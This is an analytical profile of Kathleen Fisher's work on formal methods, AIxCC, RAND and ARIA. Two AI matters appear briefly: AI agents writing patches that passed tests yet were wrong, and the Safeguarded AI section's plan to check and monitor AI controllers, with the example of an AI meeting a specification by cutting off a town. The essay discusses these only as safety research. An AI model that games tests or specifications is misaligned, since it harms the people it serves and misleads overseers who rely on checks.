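In DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025), a podcast episode about the final, Fisher says the contest points towards a future in which "software does what it's supposed to do and nothing else". HACMS is much better evidence for that. A proof of memory safety covers every input, whereas a search cannot guarantee that it found every flaw, and all seven systems missed nine of the planted flaws. AIxCC did show that defenders can find and fix many flaws in existing code cheaply, without rewriting it. Fisher's claim that the contest changed the competitors' minds is better supported. Many had expected traditional program analysis to win and AI to add little.

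Fisher led the office responsible for AIxCC and argued for the contest in public. ARIA calls it hers, and she deserves credit as its sponsor, but she didn't run it from day to day. Perri Adams was the program manager when DARPA announced it, and Andrew Carney held the job at the final. The format wasn't new. In DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in 2016, autonomous systems had attacked and defended programs written for that contest. ARIA also says AIxCC brought thousands of people together, which is true if visitors are included. DARPA recorded more than 12,500 visits to its semifinal exhibit, a mock city built to show the damage a cyberattack could do.

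### Replacing old code

Another DARPA program from her time as director, TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust), aims to remove memory-safety flaws as a class by translating C code into Rust. Rust is about as fast as C, and its compiler enforces memory safety unless the programmer turns the checks off. A line-by-line translation would have to turn them off constantly, so TRACTOR aims for idiomatic Rust, the kind a good Rust programmer would write.

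Byron Cook of Amazon pointed out on The Cognitive Revolution that translation avoids one of the usual difficulties of formal methods, which is writing a specification. The old program can serve as the specification, and the proof has to show that the new program does the same thing. But where the C program misuses memory, the Rust version has to behave differently, and somebody must decide how.

Less is on record about two other efforts. ARIA credits Fisher with leading Resilient Software Systems, an initiative to bring formal methods into wider use, and says it energised industry and researchers at the same time, but gives no specific results. AI Forward sought new directions in AI research that would produce systems the military could trust. CyberScoop's *DARPA believes AI Cyber Challenge could upend patching* (2025) reports that federal research officials, including DARPA's acting director,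 thought formal methods and language models together could nearly eliminate software flaws in critical infrastructure. Fisher has been more cautious, telling Darktrace that "there's no such thing as perfect security".

### RAND

Fisher left DARPA in the autumn of 2025, or shortly before. The agency still listed her as office director on 22 September, and her successor took over in October, according to DARPA's *Patrick Lincoln*. By 19 November she was head of RAND's cybersecurity initiative, according to Lewin's (2025) *Ex-DARPA director to lead UK moonshot factory ARIA*, which also announced her next job. She can have spent no more than about six months at RAND.

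That left little time to start anything, and her main public contribution from those months is the long interview with Cook. In it she argued, among other things, that benchmarks could push AI companies towards safer code. *Tipping the Cyber Balance* (2026), a commentary RAND published in the month she moved to ARIA, is about the same idea.

### AI for attackers and defenders

Fisher thinks AI helps attackers of every kind, from beginners who run other people's scripts to criminal gangs and government hackers. She said that colleagues who are among the world's best at taking software apart were shocked by how much the tools could do, sometimes on their own. AI also lets a hacker attack many targets at once.

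She believes the same technology can make software much safer, and that formal methods suit it unusually well. Proofs are written in formal languages, and language models are good at languages. The models have few existing proofs to learn from, but they can make their own training material. A model attempts many proofs, a checker rejects the bad ones, and the model trains on the rest. She argues more broadly in ARIA's *100 days in* (2026) that AI will advance fastest where people can tell immediately whether an answer is right.

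AI companies still need a reason to train their models this way. Fisher wants a good public benchmark that scores generated code on security and how well it stands up to formal verification. Companies already compete to produce code, and she wants them to compete on its quality too. Human programmers may find memory safety or careful input checking a nuisance, but she says a model is "not going to care".

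The interviewer asked whether the next generation of models would be superhuman at writing secure code on the first attempt. Cook said they would, and that this was already starting to happen. Fisher, who didn't make that forecast herself, said society also had to reward good code, discourage bad code and replace the bad code already in use.

Cook's experience suggests that better models won't remove the difficulty of agreeing on a specification, which he says is by far the hardest part of the work. For example, a company might require that all data be encrypted "at rest". Even a toy cipher from a cereal box is encryption of a sort, so the people writing the specification have to define which methods count. They also have to decide whether "at rest" covers data that never reaches a disk because it keeps circulating through a network. Even when a tool finds a violation, Cook says, one engineer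 will typically call it a bug and two will say it could never happen. Often the only way to settle the disagreement is to build a working attack.

This is also the best objection to letting AI do the verifying. A model that misinterprets what people want can write a valid proof of the wrong property, much as the AIxCC agents wrote patches that passed every test but were still wrong. Amazon partly addresses this problem in a product that checks chatbots' replies against written policies. A language model first translates the policy into logic. The software then generates unusual cases and shows the user what the translated rules imply in each, so that someone who knows the policy but no logic can correct the rules. When a customer later asks a question, the model translates it several times, and a theorem prover checks that the translations agree. Amazon says this gives up to 99% accuracy.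 But if the model makes the same mistake in every translation, the check will miss it.

Cook also worried that people take more risks when their tools are safer, just as they drive faster in safer cars. He recalled a company that had kept its device drivers, the programs that control hardware, outside the core of the operating system for protection. It gave up that protection and moved the drivers back in because some games ran slowly. Fisher agreed completely. She still thinks that if society put all its effort into fixing software, most of the remaining weaknesses would soon be in hardware and people.

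Fisher thinks people lack the motivation to make software secure. She told Darktrace that they have learned to feel helpless about insecure software, although "we know how to build software to much higher standards". She cites the year 2000 problem as an example of what society can do when it tries. Old programs stored years as two digits and would have mistaken 2000 for 1900, so companies and governments searched their code and fixed it in time.

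The comparison is encouraging, but it makes the security problem look easier than it is. The date bug had a fixed deadline, and everybody knew what it looked like. Security flaws come in hundreds of forms, and a company may put off looking for them for years without consequences. Fisher partly concedes this when she says that cyberattacks have been getting worse for about twenty years and that society has reacted like a frog in slowly heating water.

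### How her views have held up

She was right about the attackers. In February 2026, *LLMs are Getting a Lot Better and Faster* (Schneier, 2026) quoted a report that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had found serious flaws in some of the most heavily tested code in the world. Fuzzers had been running on this code for years, and some of the flaws had gone unnoticed for decades. In June, testimony to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that attackers were probably already exploiting previously unknown flaws they had found with AI.

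The witness's own organisation was building AI into its development process to make code harder to exploit, much as Fisher recommends. But it expected a difficult transition, in which attackers would use AI to find new flaws while defenders hardened old software.

Better code would stop only some attacks. The RAND commentary lists flawed software, misconfigured systems, excessive privileges and poor monitoring as weaknesses. It gives the example of an attacker who got in through a remote login page that did not require a second check on the user's identity. Even perfectly verified code would not have prevented this if nobody had specified that check.

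Cook's account of Amazon at the end of 2025 supports Fisher on proofs, though Amazon sells tools of this kind. Proving something about a loop in a program requires finding a statement that is true when the loop starts and stays true after every pass, which few people are good at. Cook said that AI tools were finding impressive statements of this sort, which conventional software could then check. Amazon's programmers were also using AI to write code for systems that already had proofs. The proofs caught mistakes before release, so the teams seldom had to withdraw a new version.

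The motivation is less evident. In *The Great Refactor*, Bradley and Sastry proposed in 2025 using AI to harden critical open-source code on a large scale. According to ReversingLabs, they plan to translate about 100 million lines of C and C++ into Rust by 2030. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, has since called for a fund to do this and wants the leading AI companies to contribute money, computing and engineers. She argues that if their models can find flaws on an industrial scale, the companies should help repair them on the same scale.

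## Leading a national agency: ARIA since February 2026

ARIA funds research that other British funders would probably consider too risky. It copies DARPA's methods but has no military mission, and its programs range from AI safety to synthetic biology. Fisher is its second chief executive.

### What the law provides

Parliament created ARIA through the *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022*, which lets the agency give particular weight to research that could bring large benefits but "carries a high risk of failure". ARIA can make grants and loans, invest in companies and offer prizes, in Britain or abroad, but it must consider the benefit to the UK.

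Ministers supply most of the money and appoint the chair. The chair appoints the chief executive after consulting the other non-executive board members, and a minister can block the choice only on grounds of national security. A minister appointed the founding chief executive, Ilan Gur, as the act provided. A chief executive serves a fixed term of up to five years and can serve at most two terms, so Fisher could stay until early 2036.

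Program directors serve limited terms too. In a May 2026 interview with ARIA to mark her hundredth day, Fisher said this brings in people whose ambition is still high and who look at old decisions with fresh eyes. It also reduces continuity. HACMS, her own program at DARPA, had three managers in less than five years.

In the same interview she said that in 2023 the act had authorised ARIA for ten years, and she talked about what ARIA should achieve in the next seven. The act actually received Royal Assent on 24 February 2022, according to the government's *Explanatory Notes* (2022). She was probably thinking of 25 January 2023, when the act's main provisions came into force.

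The act stops ministers from dissolving ARIA by regulation until February 2032, ten years after the act passed. After that, a minister who wanted to close the agency would have to consult it and win a vote in both Houses of Parliament. If no minister did so, ARIA's authority would continue.

The protection therefore ends about a year earlier than Fisher's dates imply. It is also limited, because Parliament could repeal the act at any time, and ministers are allowed, but not required, to fund ARIA.

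### The budget

The figures for ARIA's funding look inconsistent. They come from ARIA's announcement of Fisher's appointment and from press reports of it by Lewin, Chemistry World, and Times Higher Education (*Former Darpa official named new Aria chief executive*, 2025).

| Amount | What it covers | Given by |
|---|---|---|
| £800 million | budget for the first five years | Times Higher Education, Chemistry World |
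| at least £1 billion | budget for the four years up to 2030 | Times Higher Education |
| £1.22 billion | budget "between 2027 and 2030" | Lewin |
| over £400 million | commitments by November 2025 | ARIA, Lewin |

The £1 billion and £1.22 billion figures probably cover the same four financial years, 2026–27 to 2029–30. Rachel Reeves, then chancellor, promised at least £1 billion in June 2025, and £1.22 billion meets that promise. It averages £305 million a year, nearly twice the original budget of £160 million a year, which ARIA had not fully spent.

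ARIA had promised the £400 million to research, so it comes out of these budgets. Lewin reports that most of it falls in the later period.

Even the larger budget is small by DARPA's standards. I2O alone had a portfolio worth about £385 million.

### The appointment

ARIA announced on 19 November 2025 that it had chosen Fisher from 314 applicants. It cited HACMS, her experience running a similar portfolio at I2O, and above all her ability to "mobilise entire ecosystems", by which it meant getting many more people to work on a problem than the teams an agency pays. AIxCC, the automatic software repair contest, is good evidence of that ability.

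ARIA also said its next task was to turn its programs into breakthroughs that change industries and lives. Fisher's record on this is more mixed. AT&T used Hancock throughout its signature work, but HACMS spread mainly through further government research contracts.

Chemistry World reported that Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, called the appointment "fantastic". She was not a neutral observer, because the act makes the chief scientific adviser a member of ARIA's board, and the chair had to consult the non-executive members before choosing Fisher.

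Gur stayed on until Fisher was in post, and published a farewell note on 30 January 2026. Her hundredth day was 29 May, so she started on 19 February if ARIA counted calendar days.

Times Higher Education expected Fisher's background to raise questions about whether ARIA's programs would become more military, as ministers wanted for the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. As a counterpoint, it quoted ARIA's statement that its mission "stays the same". But that statement came from ARIA's general announcement, which didn't discuss defence research, so it doesn't directly answer the question.

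Little has happened since to suggest a military turn. In May, Fisher described national security as DARPA's mission and said ARIA's work served to make "the UK and the world a better place". The two ARIA programs she discussed concern climate tipping points and AI safety. ARIA's sponsor is still a civilian ministry, although a different one. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Machinery of government changes* (2026) records that in July 2026 the new government under Andy Burnham announced that it would abolish the science department. ARIA has moved to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

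This is weak evidence because ARIA had already launched nine programs and recruited sixteen program directors before Fisher arrived. The third group of directors will be a better test, since their programs will show more of her preferences. Applications closed on 28 September 2026 for people to start in May 2027. Pressure could also come from a minister, since the act lets ministers give ARIA binding directions in the interests of national security.

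### Crossing the valley of death

Fisher has talked most about the "valley of death", the gap between a research result and something people can use. A university group can stop after publishing a paper about a new material, but a manufacturer wants to know that a factory can make it cheaply and that it will last for years. Finding out is expensive, and the work is too routine for most research funders and too uncertain for most investors.

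ARIA's programs all face this problem because they are designed to be temporary. Fisher told ARIA that the agency does the science, prepares the ground for others and then leaves the field, so "who comes onto the field next?" She has asked every program director to write an "impact maximisation plan", which should explain who will take over the work, why they would want it, and how the science can become something that improves people's lives. She wants the directors to keep revising these plans rather than treat them as a form to fill in.

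HACMS shows why such a plan may not be enough. Fisher had counted on Pentagon buyers to demand proofs, but DARPA names none that did. A good plan can find a likely customer early enough to adapt the research to their needs, but it can't make them buy. ARIA's position is harder than DARPA's because it doesn't belong to a ministry that buys equipment on anything like the Pentagon's scale.

ARIA also has Activation Partners, outside organisations that help its researchers with engineering, investment and starting companies. Fisher gives the example of Amodo Design, which helped a team studying climate tipping points develop a modular battery system to power sensors in the extreme cold of Greenland. They went through three versions in three months, and Fisher thinks the work would otherwise have taken at least eighteen.

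Fisher added the impact plans herself, but her rule about money seems to be ARIA's existing practice, which she supports. The agency monitors teams constantly rather than waiting three years to see what a grant produces. It moves money to the teams that are succeeding and cuts funding where the work isn't going well.

This avoids spending money on dead ends, but the judgement is difficult in the kind of research ARIA exists to fund. Suppose two teams are building the same sensor. One improves an existing design and reports progress every month, while the other has a new design that won't work at all until its last part is ready. A director who looks only at monthly results will move the money to the first team and may lose the better sensor. The rule depends on directors who understand the science well enough to tell slow progress from no progress.

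### Useful failure

Fisher expects many of ARIA's programs to miss their targets. Each program has an ambitious final goal, called its "North Star", and measures of progress towards it. She says missing the goal is a problem only "if you don't learn anything in the process".

Her example is a DARPA program to make synthetic blood. In her telling, the program manager realised that it wouldn't work, but saw that the underlying technology might produce vaccines much faster. He put a small amount of money into Moderna, a Massachusetts company, to try it. Moderna later made one of the main Covid-19 vaccines from messenger RNA.

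DARPA's money helped, but the story gives the agency rather a lot of the credit for a technology that had other backers. In 2005, before Moderna existed, Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman published the chemical change that made messenger RNA far more practical as a medicine. The German company BioNTech developed a vaccine similar to Moderna's.

Fisher's test is also too easy to pass, because almost any research teaches somebody something. Her example suggests a stricter test, since the manager recognised that the original idea was failing while he still had money left, and found a better use for that money. A manager who spent the whole budget before reaching the same conclusion would also have learned something, but the program would be a much worse failure.

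### Questions from Parliament

On 8 September 2026, Fisher gave evidence to the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee. According to Times Higher Education's *Aria chief executive defends US investment partnerships* (2026), Paul Drayson, a former science minister, asked why most of the Activation Partners were American when ARIA is supposed to benefit the British economy.

Fisher replied that ARIA had made agreements with some of the world's best technology investors, on condition that they set up operations in the UK and invested all the money there. She cared more that a new company "doesn't die" than about where its investment came from. Drayson still feared that the partners would become "acquisition partners", helping foreign investors buy the best of what ARIA had paid for. Fisher didn't consider this a huge risk, and said that keeping companies in Britain was a job for the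 whole country, not only ARIA.

Fisher and Drayson were partly talking about different things. Her condition controls where the partners spend their money at the start, while he was worried about who would own a successful company ten years later. The condition, as she described it, doesn't prevent a sale. She is right that a company has to survive before its ownership matters. The law also gives her wide discretion, since ARIA need only "have regard to the desirability" of benefiting the UK. But she has made benefit to society the measure of ARIA's next phase, and taxpayers may be unimpressed if much of the profit goes abroad. Two weeks later, ARIA's *Building on what works and going further* (2026) announced five more Activation Partners.

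Most of ARIA's funding goes to London, Oxford and Cambridge, and Fisher conceded to the peers that "we are not where we want to be". ARIA was adding new hiring processes to change this. She also said that ARIA, unlike DARPA, "still has to prove its existence", though she thought it was on track for the same kind of success.

The hearing came two days after ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, decided to resign. Clifford had taken a senior job at the American AI company Anthropic and had at first planned to keep both posts. Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" because much of the research ARIA funds involves AI. She made the criticism in the committee's letter to the minister for AI, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026).

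Fisher told the Lords that she understood the concern but that ARIA had played no part in the decision. The science minister, Chris McDonald (2026), gave Onwurah an account consistent with Fisher's, saying that government officials learned of Clifford's plans on 31 July, assessed the conflict themselves, and agreed safeguards in August that would have let him stay.

Clifford remained chair until 6 November to allow an orderly handover. Until then, ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic, and he had to stay out of decisions that might give the company a disproportionate benefit. ARIA had to report to the ministry every two weeks on how it was using these safeguards, and Fisher had to make sure the board understood them. Her position was awkward because she was helping to enforce restrictions on the person who, under the act, had appointed her.

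### Safeguarded AI

The ARIA program closest to Fisher's field is Safeguarded AI, which tries to use formal methods to make AI systems trustworthy. David Dalrymple, one of the agency's first program directors, designed it, and ARIA launched it with £59 million in 2024, before Fisher took charge of the agency.

Fisher described the idea to ARIA as combining opposites. AI is flexible and easy to talk to, but it can do "something very stupid or untrustworthy". Formal methods are about as trustworthy as anything in computing, but they are very hard to use. The program is meant to test whether researchers can get the best of both "as opposed to the worst".

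Dalrymple's plan doesn't require anybody to prove things about the inside of a large neural network, which is far too complicated. The proof is about what the AI proposes to do. For an AI that helps to run an electricity grid, it would work roughly like this:

1. Experts, with help from AI tools, write a mathematical model of the grid. It includes the things they are unsure about, such as tomorrow's wind.
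2. They write a specification. One line might require the grid's frequency to stay between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz.
3. The AI proposes a way to control the grid, with a proof that, if the model is right, the chance of breaking the specification is below an agreed limit.
4. A simple conventional program checks the proof, and the operators use the controller only if it passes.
5. While the controller runs, a monitor compares the real grid with the model. If they diverge, a simpler backup takes over.

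Checking a proof is routine, even though finding one can be extremely hard. The operators therefore don't have to trust the AI that found the proof, and they can use a very capable system without understanding how it works. The monitor does the same job as the one on Carnegie Mellon's HACMS robot.

The main objection is that real-world safety is very hard to specify. An AI could keep the frequency perfect by cutting off a town. The experts can add a limit on power cuts, but then they must decide whether a hospital counts the same as a warehouse, and what to do about a patient who depends on a machine at home.

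The model can also be wrong. The seL4 team had to simplify even though it was modelling only a computer, which people had designed and documented. A model of a city or a human body would leave out far more.

These problems are manageable for a grid, because engineers have decades of experience of what goes wrong and already work to written limits. They are much worse for a general-purpose assistant that might both give medical advice and negotiate contracts, because nobody can write down everything it must never do or model everyone it might affect. The approach therefore looks most promising for machinery and infrastructure. Fisher describes its aim modestly as "more confidence in AI-based systems".
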